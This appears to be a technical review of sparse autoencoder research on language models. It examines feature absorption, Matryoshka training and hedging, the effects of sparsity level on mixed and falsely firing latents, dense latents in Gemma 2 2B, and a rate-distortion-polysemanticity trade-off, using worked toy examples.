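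Widening the dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B increased absorption in all seven designs, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents. These wider SAEs also reconstructed better, and their latents scored higher on automated interpretability. A description can predict well where a latent fires even if the latent fails to fire on some passages that fit the description, especially if the test uses mostly random text or passages where the latent fires strongly.

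Lower reconstruction error therefore comes with less absorption when it results from a denser code, and with more absorption when it results from a wider dictionary. The results across designs don't follow either pattern. At 65,536 latents, ReLU SAEs recovered the least of the language model's loss and had the worst absorption scores, so the later designs improved on both. But Gated SAEs had worse absorption scores than P-annealing SAEs, a variant with a different sparsity penalty, even though they recovered more of the loss.

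Matryoshka SAEs differed most from the rest. Bussmann and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests on their Gemma 2 2B SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Matryoshka needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK split each letter across three. Matryoshka explained slightly less of the variance. Bussmann and colleagues expected this because absorption and splitting let an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents.

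Raising L0 lowers precision. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents had high precision but low recall in sparse SAEs, and the reverse in dense SAEs. Absorption may explain only part of the low recall in sparse SAEs, because their latents may also fail to fire on weak examples. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but for rare letters such as Z, the sparsest SAEs had the best F1.

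### Does Matryoshka training exchange absorption for mixing?

Matryoshka training counters absorption by requiring the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct each activation without the later ones. Suppose the first part of the dictionary contains only the animal latent. If this latent does not fire on dogs, the first part misses both **a** and **d** on those inputs, and its squared error averaged over all inputs is 0.2. If it fires, only **d** is missing, and the error is 0.1. In an ordinary SAE, the animal latent can stay off on dogs without increasing the error, because the dog latent supplies the animal direction. Here the dog latent is in a later part of the dictionary, so it cannot reduce the first part's error.

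In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that this solution replaces absorption with hedging, because the first part of the dictionary is so narrow. The two faults differ in almost every respect:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Latents available | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
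| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Suppose the animal latent writes **a** + *t***d** with a value of 1, and the dog latent supplies the rest of **d** when needed. The first part of the dictionary has an error of 0.2t² + 0.1(1 − t)². The full dictionary has an error of 0.2t², because nothing removes the unwanted dog direction from other animals. If the two errors count equally, their total is lowest at t = 0.2, so the best animal latent contains some of the dog direction. Giving the first part's error a quarter of the full dictionary's weight reduces *t* to about 0.09. Giving it no weight eliminates the mixing but also removes the protection against absorption.

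Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE trained on one general feature and three specific ones. With a very high weight on the first part, the general latent's encoder contained positive amounts of the specific features. With zero weight, it contained negative amounts, as absorption requires. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE was almost perfect. They also show that one weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

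*HiPACE* (2026) finds a related gap in the theoretical case for Matryoshka training. If the first part has a single latent, the loss favours the direction that overlaps most with the data on average. In the paper's synthetic data, the average activation contains some of each specific feature as well as the general one, so the latent aligns with the general feature only under a further assumption, such as symmetry in the data.

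The evidence that this exchange occurs in language models is less direct. The first part of Bussmann and colleagues' SAE falls in the range of widths where ordinary SAEs hedged most, so some mixing seems likely. Chanin and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with less weight on the earlier parts. Each of the five parts had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the first had roughly a third of the full dictionary's weight. These SAEs did better than both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and one test of whether latents keep concepts separate, and they still scored well on absorption. On another test of separation, higher weights gave better results, and the researchers could not fully explain the discrepancy.

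We would expect these gains if standard Matryoshka training causes too much mixing, but they don't measure mixing itself. There is also some evidence against the idea that it adds a lot of mixing. Bussmann and colleagues found that the directions of Matryoshka latents overlapped less with one another than those of other designs, whereas latents that share mixed-in features should overlap more. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first at recovering features, but Korznikov and colleagues ranked it last. Matryoshka training probably adds some mixing, but on Gemma 2 2B at ordinary L0 values it removes far more absorption than any other design tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that its general advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200.

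### Does the evidence hold beyond spelling?

Most measurements of absorption in language models use first letters, where absorption is unusually likely. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, and SAEs have many latents that respond to single words. Many other concepts tend to occur together but don't always, and in the toy experiments this produced weaker, partial absorption. Absorption rates for such concepts could be well below those for spelling.

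SAEBench also averages the rates over the words in the model's vocabulary, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. BatchTopK's rate of 0.49 therefore does not mean that its latents miss half the occurrences in a document. The share they miss could be higher, because common words are the most likely to have latents of their own.

Results may also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on absorption and the other tests that use labelled concepts. They suspect that the small model represents concepts such as spelling too weakly for these tests to work.

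Bussmann and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve spelling, from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity kept a latent for female names that fired on both, alongside the more specific latents. This single case can't establish how common absorption is. But the loss calculation applies whenever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", so sparser codes should encourage absorption in any such hierarchy, even if the rates differ greatly from those for spelling.

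## What happens to the latents when too many are active?

When an SAE can activate more latents than an input has features, some latents mix features and others fire where their feature is absent. In synthetic data, allowing too many active latents does less damage than allowing too few. The damage is harder to judge in language models, partly because some of the latents that fire most often seem to carry real signals.

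Dense codes can be hard to interpret for three separate reasons. A latent's direction may contain parts of several features, which matters most when someone uses it to steer or edit the model. A latent may also fire weakly on inputs that lack its feature, which makes it a poor detector. And anyone explaining a single activation has more latents to read, even if every one is correct. Automated interpretability scores fall as L0 rises, but they don't show which of these problems is responsible.

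### Why spare latents leave the directions undetermined

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has the value 1 when active. One SAE has exactly these directions. Another has the tilted directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), so each latent contains a negative amount of the other feature. Both reconstruct every input exactly:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Code with the true directions | Code with the tilted directions |
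|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 30% | (1, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Feature 2 alone | 30% | (0, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Both | 10% | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Neither | 30% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Perfect reconstruction takes an L0 of 0.8 with the true directions and 1.4 with the tilted ones. If the SAE may use only 0.8 latents on average, the true directions are the only pair that reconstructs everything. If it may use 1.4 or more, both pairs have zero error, as does any other tilt between 0 and 1. The loss of a TopK or BatchTopK SAE is essentially the reconstruction error, so training can then end at any of these dictionaries.

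When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary still has the lowest possible error, but so do many others. It loses that position when L0 is too low, because mixing features then reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this difference is why their SAE could recover from a starting L0 that was too high but not from one that was too low. Their proofs cover only the case where L0 is too low.

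A sparsity penalty restores some preference for the true directions. If it adds λ to the loss for each active latent, it totals 0.8λ for the true directions and 1.4λ for the tilted ones, so the true directions have the lower loss at any positive λ. But if λ is very small, the difference may be too slight to affect training. The penalty may help explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which include one of this kind, stayed near the true L0 in the toy model over a wide range of λ.

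Dense codes can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad from 2003, which guarantees that a code is the only one of its length or shorter if it has fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active latents, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. If μ is 0.15, the guarantee covers codes of up to three latents. SAEs for language models use far more, so they have no such guarantee. Their codes may still be unique in practice, because the theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of directions.

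### The toy model at an L0 of 18

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 18 on the fifty-feature toy model, in which 11 features are active on average. Some of its latents mixed features, but many still matched a single feature. At an L0 of 5, which is about as far below 11 as 18 is above it, every latent mixed features.

Because the features in this model are at right angles to one another, an SAE with the true dictionary would have reconstructed every input exactly even at a limit of 18, leaving its spare latents at zero. The mixing at 5 lowered the error below what the true dictionary could achieve, but the mixing at 18 did not.

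This is good evidence that too high an L0 can produce mixed directions, but weaker evidence about how much harm it does. The paper presents the similarities between latents and features as heat maps, without a count of the correct latents. The harm presumably also depends on how far L0 exceeds its true value, and 18 is less than twice that value.

Whether too many latents are active also depends on the dictionary's width. An L0 of 10 would be slightly too low for the dictionary with 50 latents but too high for the one with 25, whose latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6.

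### Signs of mixing in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers can't compare latents with a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and measured how far each activation extends along each latent's direction (its projection).

A latent that contains only its own feature should have projections near zero on most inputs. Suppose instead that a latent for French poetry also contains −0.2 of the "Harry Potter" direction. On a passage where the "Harry Potter" feature has a value of 10, the projection would be about −2, although the passage has nothing to do with French poetry. The more features the latents mix, the more widely their projections should spread around zero. The histograms had these shapes:

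| L0 | Projections |
|---|---|
| 10 | Spread widely around zero |
| 200 | Much closer to zero |
| 750 | Closer still, but with an extra hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | Spread widely around zero |

The results at 10, 200 and 2,000 fit the toy model, where latents mixed features when L0 was above or below its true value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features, which would make 750 too low for some latents and too high for others.

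This can happen because a trained BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all its latents. Suppose latent A responds at about 10 when its feature is present and at up to 3 when it is absent, while for latent B these values are about 2 and up to 0.5. A needs a threshold above 3 to stay off when its feature is absent, but B needs one below 2 to activate at all. No single threshold does both, and one low enough for B lets A activate on inputs without its feature.

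A JumpReLU SAE can give A a threshold of 4 and B a threshold of 1. In the experiments on layer 12, the overlap between latents' directions rose much less at high L0 for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU performed much better on sparse probing. Its thresholds also varied more from latent to latent as L0 increased, as one would expect if training adjusted them separately.

Separate thresholds are a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate them, because the two designs also have different losses. Only JumpReLU's loss includes a penalty that favours sparser codes, and in the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, this penalty affects the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds. BatchTopK latents also have their own encoder biases, which can partly replace separate thresholds. BatchTopK relied on these biases more than JumpReLU did, but a negative bias also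 reduces a latent's value when the feature is present.

The histograms are consistent with mixing at high L0, but they are weaker evidence for it than the toy model. They pool all the latents, so they can't show which ones changed between one L0 and the next. The hump at 750 could also include latents that fire strongly and correctly on many inputs, and a wide spread could partly reflect directions along which the activations really vary a lot.

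### Latents that fire too readily

False firings are easier to measure in SynthSAEBench, where researchers know which features each input contains. There, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall but reduced precision.

A simple example shows why precision can fall so quickly. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 inputs. Its latent's response averages 4.5 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and in both cases varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The latent fires when the response exceeds a threshold:

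| Threshold | Correct firings | False firings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 | Fewer than 1 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 93 | 13 | 93% | 87% |
| 2 | 99 | 225 | 99% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds 6 correct firings and 212 false ones. Because the feature is rare, even a 2% chance of firing on each of the 9,900 inputs without it produces more false firings than there are inputs with it. The latent's contribution to L0 triples, from about 0.011 to 0.032, while its recall hardly changes.

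These numbers are similar to those in the benchmark. The benchmark's features have average values between 4 and 5, and about 34 are active at a time in 768 dimensions. By a rough calculation, random overlaps between the features' directions would make a latent's response vary by about 0.9 when its feature is absent.

A false firing can even improve the reconstruction when it makes up for a feature that has no latent of its own, as in the matching pursuit example. So error can keep falling as L0 rises while precision gets worse.

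Most of the range from 15 to 45 is below the true L0 of 34, so precision starts to fall before L0 reaches 34. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, a correct code would use fewer than 34 latents on average, so spare latents would appear at an L0 below 34. The early loss of precision therefore doesn't imply that a correct code would also have needed false firings.

The benchmark's logistic regression probes avoided the trade-off on these activations. They averaged 98.0% precision and 96.8% recall, though they used labels and a threshold chosen to maximise F1 for each feature.

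SynthSAEBench also shows that false firings and mixed directions are separate problems. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' values vary more from input to input, the latents' directions matched the true features better, but F1 fell for every design. They explain that large values make a feature's direction stand out, while small ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope also lost precision as L0 rose. But that experiment can't fully separate false firings from mixing, because a latent that responds to several features also has low precision for any one of them.

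### Are frequently firing latents artefacts?

Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens tend to be harder to interpret. They almost disappear in the sparsest JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, which suggests that overly dense codes produce them. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried to remove these latents by changing the sparsity penalty.

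One reader objected in a comment on the post that such latents might represent something the model uses constantly. If so, a penalty could split each one into several rarer latents, which might score better on interpretability but match the model's own features less closely.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequent latents result from training or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the part of every activation in the space spanned by these latents' directions, and trained new SAEs on what remained. The new SAEs had almost no frequent latents. When the researchers instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, frequent latents still appeared. Longer training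 did not reduce the number of frequent latents.

This is strong evidence that frequent latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature. The researchers matched the two sets by number of latents, but not by how much of the activations' variance removing each set took out. Frequent latents probably account for more of it, so removing the space they span changes the data more.

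Frequent latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and used the highest product as the latent's score. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Duplicate latents would also score high, but the researchers checked that these scores came from opposite pairs. They saw the same pattern in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

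Such pairs make sense if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one line, as with A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0) in the first SAE example above. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two will be active on almost every token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

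To find out what these latents represent, Sun and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Among the kinds they identified were:

| Kind of latent | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score of about 0.8 in early layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
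| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on which token comes next | Some of them change how confident the model is |

A model would need some of this information on every token. For example, knowing how long the sentence already is helps it predict a full stop. At layer 25, the alphabet latents made up 20% of the frequent latents, and the nullspace latents made up 40%.

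The 40% figure needs cautious interpretation because Sun and colleagues identified nullspace latents by their encoder patterns, not by their effect on the model. Removing some of the corresponding directions from the activations changed the model's uncertainty much more than removing those of randomly chosen latents, but removing others had almost no effect. The activity of one pair of latents was strongly correlated with that uncertainty. Removing the pair's information made the model more confident, but much less so when the researchers held fixed the scaling factor that the model applies before its output.

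A latent can also carry a real signal without representing a single concept. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents in the middle layers that seemed to track whatever topics the current text covered. One pair fired on facts about casinos and a search for a buyer in one text, and on healthcare and a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the model by steering its continuations towards one latent or the other and having a language model judge which latent each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when the examples came from other texts. They suggest that these latents mark the active topic, but they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If the latents do mark the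 active topic, an analyst looking for one fixed concept would call them polysemantic, even though the model uses them.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent latents. They think some of the rest may be noisy combinations of rarer features, which is close to the view that they are artefacts. Most of their analysis used only one L0 per layer, so it doesn't show whether the frequent latents that appear at higher L0 carry signals of the same kind. They did vary L0 for one kind of frequent latent, a pair aligned with the direction along which the activations vary most. Changing the L0 or the width didn't remove these latents or add many more.

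The two views are partly compatible, because frequent latents can together represent real information even if their individual directions are wrong. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the frequent latents of SAEs from different training runs span the same space, but that the individual latents differ.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen even without spare latents. Suppose both features are present in 90% of inputs, and each is present alone in 1%. The true directions now need an L0 of 1.82 and the tilted ones 1.84, a difference of 0.02, compared with 0.6 earlier. Sparsity can identify features that are usually absent, but it gives almost no information about the directions of features that are nearly always present together. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that frequent latents may span the space of the model's dense signals without aligning with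 those signals.

Frequent activation alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent, but it does justify checking what the latent does and studying it together with the other frequently active latents before treating its direction as a feature.

### A longer list to read

A denser code gives an analyst more active latents to read. Whether this makes the model harder to understand depends on the task, though researchers usually assume it does. Someone who searches a set of documents for places where one latent fires doesn't have to read the other latents that are active there. For someone who wants to explain a single activation, the difficulty depends on how the latents' values are distributed. Suppose 200 latents with directions at right angles to each other are active, 20 of them with a value of 5 and 180 with a value of 0.5. The 20 strongest then account for 92% of the reconstruction's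 squared length, so the analyst can ignore the rest and lose little of the reconstruction. If all 200 had the same value, any 20 would account for only 10%.

Reading the strongest latents first also avoids many false firings, which tend to be weak. At the lowest threshold in the example above, more than two-thirds of a latent's firings were false, and most of these were only just above the threshold. Reading the strongest latents first does not help with mixed directions, because a latent that contains parts of several features can fire as strongly as a correct one.

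## Must latents that stand for one concept cost sparsity or fidelity?

An SAE whose latents each stand for one concept often needs a higher L0 than an SAE with mixed latents to reach the same reconstruction error, because one mixed latent can reconstruct several features that occur together. Single-concept latents don't have to reduce fidelity, since in idealised data an SAE with a latent for every feature can reconstruct every input exactly if enough latents are allowed to be active.

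Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe a trade-off between L0, reconstruction error and polysemanticity. Their theorems help explain why mixing features in one latent can be useful in a sparse code and become unnecessary in a denser one. The theorems give less support to the paper's conclusions that features mix because they occur together, not because they are correlated, and that only different training data can remove the trade-off.

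### Adding polysemanticity to the frontier

The account's terms come from Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which describes how little information a sender can transmit while still letting a receiver rebuild a signal with a given accuracy. Here the sender transmits the SAE's code and the receiver applies the decoder. The rate *R* is L0, and the distortion *D* is the mean squared error.

The third quantity requires known features. For a dictionary of *m* latents with directions $\hat{v}_i$, and features with directions $v_\ell$, polysemanticity is

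$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points exactly along a feature contributes 0. If the features are at right angles, an equal mixture of two contributes 0.5 and an equal mixture of three contributes 0.67. The latent f₁ + 0.25·f₂, which had the lowest error in the earlier two-feature example, contributes only 0.06.

*P* depends only on the latents' directions. A dictionary whose latents all copy the same feature gets a perfect score of 0, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge. A latent with the right direction also scores 0, even if it fires on the wrong inputs. Absorption does raise *P*. The dog latent that writes **a** + **d** contributes 0.5, although it fires only on dogs.

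The three quantities come together in one function:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\; P(\theta) \le P_0\}.$$

This is the lowest L0 that any SAE θ in a given class can reach with an error of at most $D_0$ and a polysemanticity of at most $P_0$. The class fixes properties such as width and activation function. With no limit on $P$, the function reduces to the ordinary sparsity–fidelity frontier.

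### Why a stricter limit never lowers the cost

Suppose the limit on *P* drops from 0.3 to 0.1. Every SAE that meets the new limit also meets the old one, so the lowest L0 under the new limit can't be below the lowest L0 under the old one. The same is true of the lowest error at a fixed L0. This argument needs no assumptions about the features or the SAE.

The theorem assumes little, so it proves little. A stricter limit may require no loss of sparsity or fidelity, and Mencattini and colleagues say this is true for some data. Their summary that less mixing is "never a free lunch" is therefore too strong. The proof also doesn't depend on what *P* measures, so the inequality would hold even if *P* were a random number assigned to each SAE.

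The theorem also concerns the best SAE in the class, which may not be the one that training produces. For example, the mixing in the toy SAE with an L0 of 18 did not lower its error, so removing the mixing would not have reduced sparsity or fidelity.

Mencattini and colleagues looked for the trade-off in SAEs trained on synthetic data with 20 features in six dimensions and about 0.6 features active per input. They varied the number of latents that a TopK SAE could activate from one to eight and the weight of a penalty on polysemanticity from 0 to 100, and used seven random seeds. They plotted the best combinations of error and L0 under several limits on *P*. Tighter limits moved the curve towards higher error and higher L0.

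Choosing the best SAE from a smaller set can never give a better result, so the direction of this shift is not evidence of a conflict. Only its size is informative, and that is hard to extend to language models. Twenty features overlap heavily in six dimensions. If their directions are random, a latent pointing in a random direction would typically score about 0.4 on *P*, better than an equal mixture of two features at right angles. The limits in the sweep were also fairly generous. Even a limit of one active latent is above the average number of active features, and if the features fire independently, only about one input in eight contains two or more.

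The sweep can't establish that the loss of sparsity or fidelity grows as features occur together more often, though the paper also says it shows this. The listed settings vary only the limit on active latents, the penalty and the random seed, not how often features occur together.

A smaller experiment trained an SAE with three latents, at most two of them active at a time, on data with four features. The latents' directions started close to single features and rotated towards mixtures during training. The reconstruction error fell below the lowest error that single-feature latents could have reached at the same L0, so the reconstruction loss favoured mixing in this case.

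### What single-feature latents cost

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues make stronger assumptions:

- The features' directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.
- Each feature has the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise.
- The SAE has no biases.
- Each latent writes one feature or a sum of several, all with weight one, and each reconstruction includes a feature fully or not at all.

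A monosemantic SAE then has latents that each write one feature. It gains nothing from firing a latent when its feature is absent, or from firing two latents for the same feature, so the calculation can ignore both. Every active feature is now in one of two states. Either its latent fires, which adds one to L0, or the reconstruction leaves it out, which adds one to the squared error. Averaged over all inputs,

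$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of active features}].$$

The right-hand side is the true L0. If the true L0 is 11, a monosemantic SAE with an L0 of 5 has an error of exactly 6. Raising its L0 to 11 brings the error to zero, as long as every feature has a latent. A feature without a latent adds its frequency to the error, however many other latents fire.

Whether one latent trades for exactly one unit of error depends on the assumptions. If features' values vary, omitting a feature adds the square of its value to the error, so leaving out weak features adds little error. If their directions overlap, the error is no longer a count of missing features. Mencattini and colleagues therefore present these results as principles, not as exact descriptions of SAEs trained on language models.

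Mixed latents can bring the sum of *D* and *R* below the true L0. In the example with dogs and animals, absorption gave zero error with an L0 of 0.3, although 0.4 features were active on average. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that keeping a general latent active on specific cases can raise the sparsity penalty. It also notes that an SAE with one latent per concept needs at least as many latents as there are concepts.

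### Three features and two latents

A small case shows when a mixed dictionary does better. An SAE has two latents, both of which may be active, and the data has three features:

| Features present | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 alone | 10% |
| 2 alone | 10% |
| 3 alone | 20% |
| 1 and 2 | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 5% |
| 2 and 3 | 5% |
| All three | 5% |
| None | 25% |

Features 1 and 2 are each present on 40% of inputs and feature 3 on 35%, so the true L0 is 1.15. The best monosemantic SAE leaves out feature 3, the rarest, and has an error of 0.35 and an L0 of 0.80.

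The alternative is one latent that writes features 1 and 2 together and another that writes feature 3. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the squared error on an input is the number of features the reconstruction leaves out plus the number it wrongly includes. The joint latent is therefore off by one whenever exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present. This happens on 30% of inputs, which gives an error of 0.30. L0 depends on when the joint latent fires:

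| Latents | When the joint latent fires | Error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | – | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1 + 2 and 3 | Both features present | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 + 2 and 3 | Either feature present | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The paper specifies that the joint latent fires only when both features are present. The mixed SAE then has both lower error and lower L0 than the best monosemantic one. If the joint latent fires when either feature is present, the mixed SAE has lower error but higher L0.

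However, a TopK encoder without biases can't follow the paper's rule here. For the latent not to fire on feature 1 or feature 2 alone, its response to each would have to be zero or negative, so its response to both together, which is the sum of the two, could never be positive. The latent would instead fire on either feature. If its value could vary, it would add half of each feature to the reconstruction when only one was present, and the error would fall to 0.15 at an L0 of 0.90. The paper's assumptions understate how much this kind of mixing can reduce the error, because they require each feature to be fully present or fully absent in the reconstruction.

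The dictionary has only two latents, so the limit of two active latents has no effect. The mixing is hedging because the narrow dictionary causes it. For single-feature latents, an error of at most 0.40 requires an L0 of 0.75, and at most 0.38 requires 0.80. With two such latents, the error cannot fall below 0.35 at any L0. Mencattini and colleagues describe this frontier as a staircase, since the set of features with latents can only change one whole feature at a time. A third latent would allow zero error at an L0 of 1.15.

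They also conclude that splitting can emerge in a narrow SAE for the same reason as hedging. In their splitting example, one latent writes features 1 and 2 together, and the other writes feature 1 when it occurs without feature 2. If two latents may fire, splitting can't give a lower error than separate latents for features 1 and 2. Neither dictionary reconstructs feature 3, and the split one also fails to reconstruct feature 2 when feature 1 is absent. But splitting reduces L0, because only one latent fires when features 1 and 2 are both present. If only one latent may fire, splitting can also reduce the error. This fits the earlier finding that splitting is more common in sparser SAEs.

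### A denser code makes separate latents affordable

Now suppose a TopK SAE is wide enough to have one latent for each of the seven combinations of features. With at most one latent active, it can reconstruct every input exactly. When only features 1 and 2 are present, the encoder gives their joint latent a value of 1.41, the latent for all three features 1.15, and the latents for feature 1 or feature 2 alone 1, so it keeps the joint latent. Since 75% of inputs contain at least one feature, L0 is 0.75.

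Single-feature latents can't match this at the same L0:

| Limit on L0 | Lowest error with mixed latents | Lowest error with single-feature latents | Cost in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising L0 from 0.75 to 1.15 steadily reduces the extra reconstruction error from keeping features separate to zero. At lower L0, this extra error must first rise from zero, because at an L0 of 0 neither dictionary reconstructs anything and their errors are equal. But the nested-sets argument does show that, for any given error, loosening the limit on L0 can't raise the lowest polysemanticity that an SAE in the class could reach.

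Density therefore does not by itself make a code polysemantic. Allowing more latents to fire never rules out the monosemantic dictionary, and may make its reconstruction error competitive. Training may still produce a mixed dictionary, because mixed dictionaries can reconstruct equally well, as in the earlier example with tilted directions.

Even at zero error, single-feature latents still need a higher L0 than the seven-latent dictionary, 1.15 active latents compared with 0.75. Mencattini and colleagues call this excess the rate tax. They prove that if the best SAE within a given L0 limit mixes features, and no monosemantic SAE within that limit matches its error, then any monosemantic SAE that does match it must exceed the limit. This conclusion restates the premise, but the theorem is useful because it also gives the size of the excess, which follows from the sum of *D* and *R*. A monosemantic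 SAE needs an L0 equal to the true L0 to reach zero error.

Separating the features raises the rate partly because rate is measured here by L0. Both zero-error codes identify exactly which features are present, so they carry the same information, about 2.7 bits per input in this example. The seven-latent code has fewer active latents, but each is chosen from more alternatives. Separating the features would not raise the rate in Shannon's sense here, and measures based on description length can take this into account.

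### Do features mix because they occur together or because they are correlated?

Mencattini and colleagues argue that features mix because they occur together, and that explanations based on correlation are "at best a proxy". Two features can occur together often without being correlated, if each is common on its own. Chanin and colleagues, however, found that mixing followed correlation and that independent features did not mix.

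Most of this disagreement comes from the decoder bias, which the theorems of Mencattini and colleagues set to zero and which Chanin and colleagues trained. Suppose feature 1 has a latent that fires with a value of 1 exactly when the feature is present, and feature 2 has no latent. The latent's direction contains an amount *a* of feature 2, and the bias contains an amount *b*. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, training minimises

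$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_2 - a\,c_1 - b)^2\big].$$

This is a linear regression of feature 2 on feature 1, and *b* is its intercept. Without an intercept, the best *a* is the share of feature 1's inputs that also contain feature 2:

$$a = P(2 \mid 1).$$

With one, it is the difference that feature 1 makes to the frequency of feature 2:

$$a = P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1).$$

The first quantity measures co-occurrence, and the second has the same sign as the correlation. With the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues used, the two formulas give:

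| Relation between the features | Amount of feature 2 without a bias | Amount with a trained bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The last column has the same pattern of signs as their SAEs trained with a low L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also left biases out of their proofs, where they note that mixing requires only co-occurrence, not correlation. The two groups therefore largely agree when they make the same assumptions. SAEs for language models normally have a trained decoder bias, so correlation is the better guide to mixing in a narrow dictionary.

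The type of limit on active latents also matters. Mencattini and colleagues consider TopK, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly trained BatchTopK SAEs. TopK limits the number of active latents separately for each input, and under that limit a trained bias may not prevent independent features from mixing.

Suppose two independent features are each present on 20% of inputs and each has its own latent, but only one latent may fire on each input. Both features are present on 4% of inputs, and suppose latent 1 responds more strongly on all of these. Feature 2 is then missing from the reconstruction only when latent 1 fires, because on every other input it is either absent or reconstructed by latent 2. The missing part of feature 2 is therefore correlated with latent 1, even though the two features are uncorrelated. A bias containing feature 2 would add error on the 64% of inputs with neither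 feature, so the best bias is zero. The reconstruction is best when latent 1 contains 0.2 of feature 2, because feature 2 is missing on a fifth of the inputs where latent 1 fires.

BatchTopK can avoid this by dropping the weakest responses in the batch, whichever inputs they occur on. If feature 2's weak responses are no more common when feature 1 is present, the missing part of feature 2 is unrelated to latent 1, and the bias can supply its average. This is consistent with the five-feature BatchTopK experiment, in which uncorrelated features did not mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK, which they did not test separately, but this calculation suggests that the result for uncorrelated features may not. Training TopK SAEs with a decoder bias on independent features would show whether it does.

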